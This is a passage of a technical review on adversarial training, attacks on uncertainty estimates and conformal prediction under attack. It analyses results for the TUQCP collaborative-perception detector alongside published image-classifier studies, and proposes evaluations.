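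A more recent approach builds the attack into the definition of the posterior. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) uses generalised Bayesian inference, which allows a loss other than the usual likelihood, with an adversarial version of the negative log-likelihood as the loss. The resulting posterior favours weights that predict well under attack. It is not presented as an approximation of the ordinary posterior, so it avoids Feng and colleagues' complaint about Adv-BNN. The paper also derives certificates, which are mathematical bounds on the expected error on new data, and describes them as the first rigorous ones for such a posterior in linear regression.

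Linear regression is a convenient case because the worst attack has an exact formula. If an attacker can change every input value by up to $\varepsilon$, the largest possible error is

$$|y - w\cdot x| + \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

With weights of 3 and −2 and a budget of 0.10, the attack adds exactly 0.5 to the error. A researcher can compute this increase for every draw of the weights without relying on PGD. Deep networks have no formula for this increase, so a posterior defined the same way would again depend on how good the training attack is.

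## How do the gains and losses change with attack strength?

Attack strength depends on at least three settings. The training budget limits the attacks used to train the network, so it affects the weights and therefore performance on clean inputs too. The test budget changes only the inputs at evaluation. The number of steps controls how thoroughly PGD searches within either budget.

Huang and colleagues varied the attack budget and number of steps for TUQCP, but they changed the training and test attacks together. Oddly, TUQCP did best at the middle budget, and training with the smallest budget reduced clean AP more than training with a budget five times as large.

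### TUQCP at five attack settings

Huang and colleagues trained DiscoNet with full TUQCP at five PGD settings, all with a step size of 0.1. They tested each version on clean messages and under an attack with the settings used in its training. The table gives AP at an overlap of 0.5.

| Budget ε | Steps | Clean | Attacked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25 | 41.43 | 41.39 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 54.48 | 47.74 | 6.74 |
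| 0.9 | 25 | 17.71 | 17.70 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 56.25 | 54.04 | 2.21 |
| 0.5 | 35 | 42.87 | 41.30 | 1.57 |

The clean scores are easier to interpret because all five versions used the same test messages and differed only in training. The scores under attack reflect both the training and the difficulty of the test. With 15 steps, TUQCP scored 6.3 points more under attack than with the default 25, but some of that gain may come from an easier test. Its average uncertainty loss under attack was also much lower (133 compared with 467), so its spreads probably matched its errors better.

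At a budget of 0.9, adversarial training did more harm than an attack does to an undefended detector. The trained detector's clean AP was 17.7, lower than the 25.3 that undefended DiscoNet scored with two attackers present. The attack lowered AP by only another 0.01 points, but the detector had already become bad at detection in general. A detector that had only learned to ignore its partners would also be immune to their attacks, but it should score about as well as a single vehicle, which reached 46.5 in Su, Li and colleagues' test.

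The small difference at a budget of 0.1 is less suspicious, since a small attack may do little damage. But that version's clean AP is also below the single-vehicle score, so it seems to have lost the benefit of collaboration.

### Does the perturbation's visibility explain the pattern?

TUQCP's problem at a perturbation budget of 0.9 must have arisen during training, because the detector trained at that budget did just as badly on clean messages as on attacked ones. Huang and colleagues write that TUQCP performs better when perturbations are moderately noticeable and that at 0.9 it struggles to distinguish malicious information. That doesn't explain the poor results on clean messages, which contain no malicious information.

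A modified version of the explanation could still work. If a perturbation of 0.1 is too faint to recognise, training may make the detector rely less on all messages, including unattacked ones. At 0.5, the detector could learn to recognise attacked messages and treat only those differently, which would preserve more clean AP.

If this is right, however, the AP of 47.7 at a budget of 0.5 overstates the detector's robustness. An attacker who may change values by up to 0.5 can also change them by only 0.1, and a good attacker would do so if faint perturbations are harder to recognise. PGD would often miss these fainter attacks because its repeated steps tend to push values to the edge of the budget. Testing the detector trained at 0.5 against an attack of 0.1 would show whether fainter attacks do more damage, and requires no retraining.

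Huang and colleagues also write that TUQCP still significantly outperforms undefended DiscoNet across these settings. The undefended score of 25.3 comes from an attack with a budget of 0.5 and 25 steps, so it is a fair baseline for only one row of the table. At a budget of 0.9, TUQCP scored below this baseline despite its adversarial training. At 0.1, it scored 16 points above it, but the undefended detector would presumably also do better against a smaller attack. If the undefended detector scored above 41.4 AP at that budget, TUQCP would be worse than no defence both with and without attackers.

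### Why the smallest budget should cost the least

DiscoNet's clean AP was 41.4 with a training budget of 0.1, 54.5 with 0.5 and 17.7 with 0.9. The rise between 0.1 and 0.5 is unexpected, since one would expect clean AP to fall as the budget grows. With a budget of zero, the attack can't change anything, so adversarial training becomes ordinary training. DiscoNet with only the uncertainty head is close to this case and had a clean AP of 68.8, so one would expect clean AP to start near that value.

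Every perturbation within a budget of 0.1 is also within a budget of 0.5. For any given weights, the worst-case loss is therefore at least as high at the larger budget, which makes training at 0.1 the easier task. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) adds that the attacker's search becomes easier as the budget shrinks. A drop in clean AP of 27 points at 0.1 and only 14 at 0.5 is therefore very surprising, although none of this proves that clean AP must fall steadily as the budget grows.

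Image classifiers show a more regular pattern. *SORA* (2026) compares several fast adversarial training methods, which save computation by using very few attack steps. The table gives clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, followed by accuracy under ten steps of PGD. The falling scores under attack suggest that the test budget increased along with the training budget.

| Method | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
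|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 87.4 / 66.4 | 79.1 / 48.7 | 69.4 / 37.5 | 61.2 / 29.2 |
| SORA | 87.9 / 66.9 | 79.9 / 48.6 | 72.2 / 37.3 | 67.7 / 27.1 |
| MultiGrad | 87.6 / 66.5 | 80.6 / 43.3 | 73.5 / 36.7 | 74.9 / 0.0 |
| ATAS | 90.6 / 61.5 | 87.3 / 41.9 | 86.9 / 12.1 | 83.9 / 8.9 |

With N-FGSM and SORA, every increase in the budget lowered clean accuracy. The difference between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack also grew, from 21 points at the smallest budget to 32 for N-FGSM and 41 for SORA at the largest. In TUQCP, the difference was largest at the middle budget and nearly zero at the budgets on either side.

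The fixed step size may have contributed to TUQCP's odd result. At a budget of 0.1, one step of 0.1 reaches the limit, so PGD can only leave each value unchanged or move it to one of the two limits. At a budget of 0.5, each value can take 11 positions. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* instead analyses attacks with steps of a quarter of the budget. TUQCP's training attacks differed in how finely they searched as well as in how far they could go. But a coarser search usually makes an attack weaker, which should reduce the loss of clean AP.

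A simpler possibility is that the training run at 0.1 went badly. The 13-point difference in clean AP between budgets of 0.1 and 0.5 is too large to come from the choice of ten test scenes alone, but an unstable training run could produce it. Repeating the run at 0.1 with several random seeds would be a good first check.

### How a large training budget causes failure

The collapse at 0.9 is easier to explain. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) shows that adversarially training a linear model with a large enough budget produces a constant classifier, which gives the same output for every input.

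In an invented example, a linear model multiplies a single input by a weight $w \ge 0$. Inputs of one class equal 0.6 and inputs of the other equal −0.6. An attacker can move each input towards the other class by up to $\varepsilon$, so the worst-case logistic loss is

$$\log\big(1+e^{-(0.6-\varepsilon)w}\big)$$

| Weight $w$ | Loss at ε = 0.1 | Loss at ε = 0.5 | Loss at ε = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
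| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 1.04 |

At budgets of 0.1 and 0.5, a larger weight lowers the loss, so the model learns to separate the classes. At 0.9, the best weight is zero, so the model ignores its input and gives the same output with and without an attack. TUQCP's detector still found some objects, so it can't have become completely constant, but a partial version of this failure would explain both its low AP and the tiny effect of the attack.

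Deep networks can also fail to train at budgets where a better solution exists. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* finds that large budgets make it harder for a network to escape poor initial regions. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020), the training loss did not fall at large budgets on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10. Changing the architecture, optimiser, learning rate or PGD settings made little difference. Training worked when the network started from weights adversarially trained at a smaller budget. On CIFAR-10, starting from weights trained at 8/255 made training possible at 16/255 and 32/255.

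This suggests starting TUQCP's run at 0.9 from the weights trained at 0.5, a test that would take little compute. If clean AP stayed well above 17.7, the original failure would have come from the optimisation. If it still collapsed, perturbations of 0.9 might remove too much of the information in the shared messages for the detector to learn from them.

Large budgets can also cause catastrophic overfitting, in which a network resists the fast attack used in training but fails against a stronger one. MultiGrad shows this at 16/255 in the CIFAR-10 table, with 74.9% clean accuracy and 0% under attack. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) reports that earlier fast methods do worse at larger training budgets, and proposes a method that avoids catastrophic overfitting. TUQCP's collapse looks different because its clean AP and AP under attack fell together.

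### More steps at the same budget

In TUQCP, clean AP fell by 1.8 points between 15 and 25 PGD steps and by 11.6 points between 25 and 35. The effect of extra steps should have gradually leveled off, because PGD needs only five steps to reach the edge of the budget.

In tests on classifiers, accuracy levels off as attacks take more steps. Liu and colleagues found little change in Adv-BNN's accuracy beyond 20 steps. Sournac and colleagues report EV-AT's average accuracy over clean and attacked images, which implies that accuracy under attack falls by only about 0.3 points when PGD takes 100 steps instead of 20. Both results come from attacks on trained networks, so extra steps could still matter more during training.

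Using fewer attack steps during training may help. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) proposes stopping PGD early during training and reports that this lets deep networks train with larger budgets. TUQCP's better results with 15 steps fit this idea, although the sudden fall after 25 steps is unexplained. The number of steps is also only a rough measure of attack strength, since *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* found that attacks with the same number of steps varied widely in how well they had converged.

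### Fixed training, different test budgets

Testing one network with fixed weights at several attack budgets shows how quickly its accuracy falls as the budget grows. Under a perfect attack, accuracy could never rise with the budget, so a clear rise would mean the attack was weak. TUQCP's score under attack rises from 41.4 to 47.7, but the two scores come from detectors with different weights, so the rise doesn't prove that the attack was weak.

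Sournac and colleagues attacked trained classifiers with 20 steps of PGD at budgets of 0, 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8/255. With AugMix, EV-AT was the most accurate method at every budget. But averaged over the four kinds of augmentation, their results imply that its lead over IKL-AT, the nearly identical method without evidence, falls from 3.8 points on clean images to less than 0.2 points under PGD at 8/255. EV-AT's advantage at small budgets therefore probably comes mostly from its higher clean accuracy.

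Adv-BNN shows nearly the opposite pattern. Liu and colleagues trained it with a budget of about 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, and 0.01 on ImageNet-143, a 143-class subset of ImageNet. They used 10 PGD steps in training and 20 in testing. The columns are test budgets as multiples of the training budget, and each cell lists accuracy for ordinary adversarial training, then for Adv-BNN.

| Dataset | No attack | 0.4–0.5 times | 1.0–1.1 times | 1.6–1.8 times | 2.0–2.2 times |
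|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80.3 / 79.7 | 58.3 / 68.7 | 31.1 / 45.4 | 15.5 / 26.9 | 10.3 / 18.6 |
| STL-10 | 63.2 / 59.9 | 46.7 / 51.8 | 27.4 / 37.6 | 12.8 / 27.2 | 7.0 / 21.1 |
| ImageNet-143 | 48.7 / 47.3 | 37.6 / 43.8 | 23.0 / 39.3 | 12.4 / 30.2 | 7.5 / 24.6 |

Adv-BNN is slightly less accurate on clean images but takes the lead as attacks get stronger. Its lead peaks at 14 points on CIFAR-10, close to the training budget, and at 14 and 18 points on the other two datasets, well beyond that budget. A real gain in robustness could produce this pattern, but so could randomness that misleads PGD, because a misdirected attack falls further short of the damage it could do as the budget grows. Zimmermann's averaged attack removed the lead on STL-10 at a budget of 0.035. The larger leads at higher budgets were measured with the same ordinary PGD, so they are no more reliable than the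 lead that disappeared.

The table also shows that protection doesn't end abruptly at the training budget. On CIFAR-10, accuracy with ordinary adversarial training fell steadily from 58.3% at half the training budget to 15.5% at nearly twice the budget. At 2.2 times the budget, it was about the same as random guessing among ten classes.

TUQCP's pattern therefore partly resembles that of classifiers, which can also fail to train at very large budgets and may benefit from fewer training steps. Only TUQCP shows the heavy loss at the smallest budget, the partial recovery at the middle one and the abrupt drop after 25 steps. Without results for adversarial training alone, it is also unclear how the uncertainty head's contribution changes with the budget.

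### Why feature and pixel budgets aren't comparable

The attack strengths in TUQCP and EV-AT can't be compared by their budgets, even though TUQCP's 0.5 is numerically 16 times EV-AT's 8/255. EV-AT's budget is always about 3% of the fixed range of pixel values, while TUQCP's applies to feature-map values, whose size depends on the network's weights.

Suppose a feature equals 0 for the background and 1 for a car, and the detector reports a car when the feature is above 0.5. An attacker can hide the car by lowering the feature by 0.5. Multiplying the weights that produce the feature by 10 and raising the threshold to 5 doesn't change the detector's answer on any clean message. But the attacker now needs a change of 5 to hide the car, so a budget of 0.5, which was enough before, is almost harmless.

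This could also distort comparisons between versions of the same detector. If adversarial training updates the layers that produce the feature maps, it could reduce the damage from a fixed budget partly by making the features larger. The detector would then look more robust without handling distorted messages any better, and a real attacker could send a larger distortion. Normalisation layers or weight decay might limit this effect. Researchers could check for it by reporting the budget relative to the typical feature size in each trained version.

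Even within TUQCP's experiments, attack budgets aren't directly comparable across detectors. When2com's budget of 0.3 didn't necessarily make for a weaker attack than the other detectors' 0.5, because its features may have a quite different scale. If the raw data in early fusion were point coordinates in metres, a budget of 0.5 would let the attack move every coordinate by up to half a metre.

### Attacks that no budget describes

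Many harmful changes don't fit a limit on the largest change to any one value. Sournac and colleagues tested their classifiers on 15 common types of image corruption, including noise, blur and weather, each at five levels of severity. With basic augmentation, EV-AT was 79.9% accurate on the corrupted images and IKL-AT 76.7%. Both lost about 8 points compared with clean images, so EV-AT's lead was about the same on corrupted images as on clean ones.

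*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* describes attacks on shared perception that shift a real car's apparent position by no more than half a metre in each frame. Over several frames, these small errors mislead the software that tracks the car and predicts its path. The attacked vehicle may then brake for a car that isn't entering its lane, or fail to react to one that is. In simulated driving, the first kind of attack caused unwarranted braking in 75% of scenarios, and the second increased the risk of a collision in 40%.

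A maximum-norm budget is a poor measure of this danger because the harm depends on which object moves, in which direction and for how long. The attack changes less than 0.04% of the locations in the feature map, whereas PGD in TUQCP's tests can change all of them. AP can also fail to reflect the danger. If the box for a 2-metre-wide car shifts sideways by half a metre, the overlap is 0.6, so the box still counts as correct at a threshold of 0.5.

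Existing defences detected fewer than 13% of these attacks, partly because they look for large disagreements between vehicles or across the whole feature map. The tests did not include TUQCP. The paper's own defence checks the features around individual objects that affect driving decisions, and it detected 58–84% of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%.

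## Can an attacker manipulate the uncertainty estimate itself?

An attacker can make a network overconfident or underconfident, often without changing its prediction. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) made an image classifier more confident in almost all of its errors than in its correct answers. The perturbations changed pixel values by about one level, and accuracy stayed the same. Adversarial training probably limits such attacks, but the evidence comes from image classifiers, not from detectors with a variance output like TUQCP's.

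### Falsely sure and falsely unsure

Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, distinguish overconfidence attacks, which lower the uncertainty estimate, from underconfidence attacks, which raise it. If a system rejects uncertain inputs, an overconfidence attack makes it accept errors it should have rejected. An underconfidence attack makes it reject correct answers, which can overwhelm the people who check rejected cases or lead them to ignore the system. In a vehicle, the equivalents would be relying on a misplaced bounding box and braking for no reason.

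What counts as a successful attack is less obvious for uncertainty than for labels, because there is no true uncertainty to compare the estimate with. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues propose that the attack should weaken the link between high uncertainty and a high chance of error.

An attacker can lower the uncertainty estimate more easily if the prediction doesn't also have to be wrong. One early defence used the variance between dropout runs to reject 96% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10, with a false-positive rate of 1%. A later attack got past it 98% of the time, but needed large perturbations. It had to push each image across the decision boundary, where the variance rises, and then further until the runs consistently produced the same wrong class. An attacker who doesn't need a wrong label can instead push the image towards the class the network already predicts, which reduces the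 variance without crossing the boundary.

### Reversing the ranking

Galil and El-Yaniv's attack lowers the network's confidence when its answer is right and raises it when the answer is wrong. In an invented example, a system accepts answers with a confidence of at least 0.7:

| Image | Output | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorry | Lorry | 0.80 (accepted) | 0.55 (rejected) |
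| Bus | Lorry | 0.60 (rejected) | 0.90 (accepted) |

The attack takes one step along the sign of the gradient of the confidence. If this changes the label, it halves the step and tries again, up to 15 times. The attacker has to know which predictions are correct, or have another model that can estimate this well.

Galil and El-Yaniv measured the damage with average selective risk, which is the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all coverage levels. They tested EfficientNetB0, a classifier with 77.7% accuracy on ImageNet, against an attacker who knew its weights. The table's risk values for perfect, random and worst rankings follow from that accuracy.

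| Ranking of the answers by confidence | Average selective risk |
|---|---|
| Perfect (all errors last) | 2.7% |
| Network without an attack | 6.9% |
| Random | 22.3% |
| Network attacked, budget 0.0005 | 29.2% |
| Network attacked, budget 0.005 | 55.3% |
| Worst possible (all errors first) | 55.8% |

A budget of 0.005 is 1.3 pixel levels, much less than the usual 8, but it produced nearly the worst possible ranking. Almost all of the most confident 20% of answers were wrong. The smaller budget is an eighth of a pixel level, so saving the image in an 8-bit format would erase the perturbation. Feature maps sent between vehicles can use finer steps, so tiny changes could survive there.

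Other kinds of uncertainty estimate did little better. With 30 runs of Monte Carlo dropout on another network, the average selective risk rose from 9.5% to 62.3%. Attacking the network's ordinary confidence with dropout switched off did more damage than attacking the entropy of the 30 runs, so the attacker didn't need to target the dropout estimate. An ensemble of ten networks was somewhat more resistant, but its risk still rose from 6.3% to 51.1%.

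Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked SelectiveNet, which has a separate output trained to decide when to reject an image. One version accepted 77.8% of CIFAR-10 images and misclassified 0.67% of those. Under attack, at the same coverage, it misclassified 8.29% of the images it accepted. The highest possible rate was 8.30%, which it would reach if it accepted every image it misclassified (6.46% of the full set). Learning when to reject therefore gave almost no protection.

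An attacker without access to the weights does less damage. When Galil and El-Yaniv computed the perturbations on ten other networks, EfficientNetB0's risk at a budget of 0.005 rose to 18.5%, compared with 55.3% when they used its own weights.

They also tested a version of EfficientNetB0 trained with adversarial examples, and concluded that standard adversarial training gives no significant protection. Their figures do show some protection at the smaller attack budget of 0.0005, where the average selective risk was 14.5% for this version and 29.2% for the ordinary one. At 0.005, the risks were about 57% and 55%. The training method, AdvProp, is also a poor representative of adversarial training because its purpose is to improve recognition of ordinary images, so it isn't clear from this test how a network trained to resist strong attacks would do.

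### The uncertainty span

Three years later, Ledda and colleagues tested networks that were trained for robustness. Instead of choosing one goal for the attacker, they measured the uncertainty span, which is the range of entropy that an attacker can reach within the budget:

$$\text{span}(x) = \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} H\big(f(x+\delta)\big) - \min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} H\big(f(x+\delta)\big)$$

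Here $H$ is the entropy of the class probabilities. PGD searches for the lower end of the span by pushing the output towards complete certainty in the predicted class, and for the upper end by pushing it towards equal probabilities for all classes. It may miss the true extremes, so a measured span can be too narrow but not too wide.

Suppose a system rejects any image whose predictive entropy is above 1.0 nat, and an image starts at 0.6. An attacker who can move the entropy anywhere between 0.1 and 1.5 can force a rejection. If the attacker can only move it between 0.5 and 0.8, the system will always accept the image.

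### Why adversarial training lowers confidence

Ledda and colleagues argue that adversarial training raises the entropy of a classifier's outputs on clean images. Take all inputs that look exactly like $x$, and suppose that a share $z$ of them belong to class A and the rest to class B. Standard training minimises

$$-z\log\alpha-(1-z)\log(1-\alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is the predicted probability of class A. The minimum is at $\alpha = z$, so the classifier reports the true share.

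Now suppose an attacker can lower the probability of the correct class by $\beta$. The loss becomes

$$-z\log(\alpha-\beta)-(1-z)\log(1-\alpha-\beta)$$

Setting its derivative with respect to $\alpha$ to zero gives

$$\frac{z}{\alpha-\beta}=\frac{1-z}{1-\alpha-\beta}\quad\Rightarrow\quad \alpha = z-\beta(2z-1)$$

With $z = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the predicted probability is 0.74 instead of 0.9, and the entropy rises from 0.325 to 0.573 nats. The prediction has to be lower because of the inputs from class B. If the classifier gave class A a probability of 0.9, class B would have only 0.1, which the attack could reduce to zero, making the loss infinite. At 0.74, the attacked probabilities of the correct class are 0.54 for A and 0.06 for B, the same 9-to-1 ratio as the true shares.

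This derivation assumes two classes, unlimited data and training that reaches an equilibrium. It also treats $\beta$ as fixed and equal for both classes, and works only if $\beta$ is below 0.5. In a real network, $\beta$ depends on the weights, and the purpose of adversarial training is to reduce it. Ledda and colleagues describe the theory as a compass rather than an exact account.

If an attacker can move the probability of class A by up to 0.2 in either direction, the entropy values they can produce span 0.61 nats for a classifier that starts at 0.9 and 0.46 nats for one that starts at 0.74. In this example, the classifier with higher entropy on clean inputs has the narrower span, but higher clean entropy doesn't guarantee this.

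Ledda and colleagues add that with two classes, entropy is highest at the decision boundary, so a network that stops attackers from crossing the boundary also limits how unsure they can make it. This limit is weak, because a class probability of 0.51 keeps the label while entropy is almost at its maximum. With ten classes the limit is even weaker, since a network that gives "car" a probability of 0.4 and every other class 0.067 still outputs "car" with an entropy of 1.99 nats, out of a possible 2.30.

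### Results on 23 robust models

Ledda and colleagues attacked 15 CIFAR-10 models and 8 ImageNet models from RobustBench, using 8,000 images from each dataset and 150 steps of PGD. They limited perturbations to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Excluding one unreliable result, the mean entropy span ranged from 0.34 to 0.92 nats on CIFAR-10 and from 1.35 to 2.27 nats on ImageNet, where the highest possible entropy is 6.91 nats.

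The table lists some of these models by their RobustBench labels, which combine an author's name with a year. The last three columns give accuracy minus confidence, averaged over the images. A positive value means the model is underconfident.

| Model | Accuracy under attack | Mean span | Clean | After overconfidence attack | After underconfidence attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Addepalli 2022 | 52.5% | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
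| CIFAR-10, Peng 2023 | 71.1% | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| CIFAR-10, Engstrom 2019 | 49.3% | 0.82 | 0.09 | −0.06 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10, Xu 2023 | 63.9% | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| ImageNet, Liu 2023 (ConvNeXt-L) | 58.5% | 1.35 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet, Engstrom 2019 | 29.2% | 2.27 | 0.06 | −0.20 | 0.20 |

On clean images, 21 of the 23 models were underconfident, as the theory predicts. This gave them some protection, because an overconfidence attack first has to offset the underconfidence. Only nine models were overconfident after the attack.

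But a narrow span doesn't mean the uncertainty is useful. A network that gave every class the same probability for every image would have a span of zero, but its uncertainty would be useless. The Addepalli model has the narrowest reliable span on CIFAR-10, yet its confidence on clean images is about 39 points below its accuracy of 86%.

Accuracy under attack is also an unreliable predictor of the span. Across the 14 CIFAR-10 models with reliable results, the rank correlation between higher accuracy under attack and a narrower span is only 0.44. The Xu model has the widest span, although its 63.89% accuracy under attack is in the middle of the group. The excluded model, Kang 2021, has a span of just 0.15, but its architecture is known for gradient masking, so PGD may have failed to find the extremes.

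The wide span mattered in practice when Ledda and colleagues used entropy to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from 800 images in ten classes that the models had never seen. The AUROC here is the probability that a random unfamiliar image has higher entropy than a random familiar one. An overconfidence attack on the unfamiliar images lowered it from 0.840 to 0.348 for the Xu model, so the model was usually more certain about those images than about the familiar ones. The AUROC of the other five models in this test also fell substantially, from 0.82–0.84 to 0.64–0.68, but their entropy still had some value as a warning.

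Ledda and colleagues conclude that developers can rely on existing robust models instead of building a special defence against uncertainty attacks. The experiment doesn't support a conclusion this strong, because all 23 models it tested are robust. Without an undefended model under the same attack, it is impossible to tell how much adversarial training narrowed the spans.

Even a span of 0.37 nats may be enough for an attack like Galil and El-Yaniv's. Suppose a wrong answer has an entropy of 1.2 nats and a right one 0.9, and the attacker can move each by half the span. The wrong answer falls to about 1.0 and the right one rises to about 1.1, which reverses their ranking. Testing this on the 23 models would require pushing the entropy of right and wrong answers in opposite directions and measuring how well entropy still separates them.

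### How attacks break conformal coverage

Conformal calibration works even with a poor uncertainty estimate, but its guarantee doesn't cover attacked inputs. An attacker can break it by changing either the prediction or the spread.

In the earlier calibration example, the scores were 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.4, 1.9 and 3.2, and an interval contained the true value if its score was at most 1.9. Suppose an attacker perturbs nine similar inputs.

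| Change | Intervals that contain the truth |
|---|---|
| No attack | 8 of 9 |
| Attack doubles every error | 4 of 9 |
| Attack halves every spread, boxes don't move | 4 of 9 |
| Attack doubles every error, and the network doubles every spread | 8 of 9 |

Halving the spread reduces coverage as much as doubling the error, even though the boxes do not move. If the network detects the attack and widens its spreads in proportion to the error, coverage does not fall.

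*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks on computer networks, gives the general formula. If $F_{\text{clean}}$ and $F_{\text{adv}}$ are the shares of clean and attacked scores below a given value, and $\hat q$ comes from clean data, then

$$\text{coverage under attack} = F_{\text{adv}}(\hat q) < F_{\text{clean}}(\hat q) \approx 1-\alpha$$

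where $1-\alpha$ is the target coverage. The inequality holds when the attack pushes scores upwards. Coverage can fall all the way to zero if the attacker drives the probability of the true class low enough.

Calibrating on attacked data can restore coverage. In the example, doubling all the scores raises the factor from 1.9 to 3.8, and coverage under the attack returns to 8 of 9. But if nobody attacks, the intervals are twice as wide as they need to be.

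A conformal classifier has the same problem, but it outputs a set of classes instead of an interval. The set should contain the true class, and a larger set is less useful. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that an attacker can also make the sets much larger without reducing coverage, which is the conformal version of an underconfidence attack.

### Training and calibrating for attacks

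*The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) applied the same attack to the calibration and test images. For networks without adversarial training, the prediction sets had good coverage under attack but were useless because the average set included nearly every class in the dataset. On clean images, the average set held 1.03 classes for CIFAR-10 and 2.39 for CIFAR-100. With adversarial training, the average set under AutoAttack held 2.5 classes for CIFAR-10 and 14.3 for CIFAR-100, with 92–93% coverage.

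These sets are still large, partly because adversarial training causes high entropy. Liu, Cui and colleagues therefore proposed uncertainty-reducing adversarial training, which changes the training loss by penalizing the entropy of the outputs for attacked images, by giving more weight to images whose true class ranks near the top but not first, or by doing both. With 100 classes and one of their settings, an image has a weight of 1 if its true class ranks first, about 4.8 if it ranks second, and 1.4 if it ranks 51st. The idea is that a conformal set can stay small if the true class ranks near the top, so training should focus less on images whose true class ranks far down.

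| Training | CIFAR-100, coverage | CIFAR-100, set size | Caltech-256, coverage | Caltech-256, set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 92.0% | 14.3 | 94.4% | 23.7 |
| With entropy penalty | 91.9% | 13.3 | 93.4% | 21.2 |
| With ranking weights | 91.2% | 11.6 | 93.5% | 18.5 |

On Caltech-256, which has larger photographs in 257 classes, the ranking weights shrank the prediction sets by about a fifth, though slightly lower coverage may explain a small part of this. The method also lowered ordinary accuracy, which Liu, Cui and colleagues accept because their goal is better prediction sets.

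Liu, Cui and colleagues also tested an attack that maximises entropy. On CIFAR-100, the average prediction set held 23.8 classes with ordinary adversarial training, 21.8 with the entropy penalty and 22.9 with the ranking weights. For ordinary adversarial training, this is the same size as under a 100-step PGD attack on the label, so maximising entropy did no extra harm. But this attack makes the network underconfident, and coverage is more at risk from an attack that makes it falsely confident. Coverage in this test was very close to the 90% target, but that depends on calibrating against the same attack, which they name as a limitation.

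Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, consider a developer who doesn't know how strong the test attack will be. They show that coverage never falls as the calibration attack gets stronger, so the developer can use it to control coverage. If a target of 90% comes with a tolerance of 3 points either way, one calibration attack can keep coverage between 87% and 93% over a whole range of test attacks. A stronger calibration attack moves this range towards stronger test attacks but doesn't widen it. The width of the range is

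$$\frac{\text{tolerance}}{\|\nabla f\|\; g}$$

where $\|\nabla f\|$ measures how quickly the predicted probability changes with the input, and $g$ is the density of predictions near the cut-off. If a network is half as sensitive to its input and $g$ stays the same, the range is twice as wide. This is a good reason to combine adversarial training with conformal calibration, since adversarial training reduces that sensitivity.

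Qian and Xing's theory covers only small perturbations, and their experiments use the one-step fast gradient sign method for training, calibration and testing. A multi-step attack with the same perturbation budget could raise the scores more, so a developer who calibrated with the one-step attack would get less coverage than expected. An attack on the uncertainty might also affect the scores differently from the label attack used for calibration.

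Certified methods guarantee coverage against every perturbation within a budget. The first combined conformal prediction with randomised smoothing, which averages the network's outputs over random noise. Yan, Romano and Weng found in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) that this method's guarantee was flawed in practice and that its prediction sets could include every class. Their method corrects the guarantee and makes the sets up to 4.4 times smaller on CIFAR-10 and up to 16.9 times smaller on ImageNet. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) reviews earlier work that instead uses neural network verification to maintain coverage under attack.

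### TUQCP's untested spread

The test attacks that Huang and colleagues reported on TUQCP target the classification and box losses, not the predicted spread. AP couldn't reveal an attack on the spread, because an attacker could shrink every spread to a tenth of its size without changing AP.

The attack would be easy to set up with PGD, which could minimise the sum of $\log\hat\sigma$ over all coordinates, with a penalty for moving the boxes. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest a more harmful version for regression, which treats predictions with above-median loss as errors, lowers their variance and raises the variance of the rest. This version would make TUQCP assign its lowest uncertainty to its worst boxes.

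TUQCP's adversarial training may offer some protection, but the two-class argument doesn't apply to it, because that argument concerns class probabilities and TUQCP outputs its spread separately. Training against attacks on the classification loss won't necessarily make the spread harder to manipulate. Calibration doesn't help if the calibration factor comes from clean frames, as seems likely, because a spread that an attack has made too small then stays too small.

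An evaluator could measure the equivalent of the uncertainty span by finding the smallest and largest spread an attacker can produce for each box within the budget of 0.5. They should also report how many of the nominal 90% intervals still contain the true coordinates when the spread is smallest. These measurements require no retraining, and comparing them between the version with the head alone and full TUQCP would show whether adversarial training makes the spread harder to manipulate.
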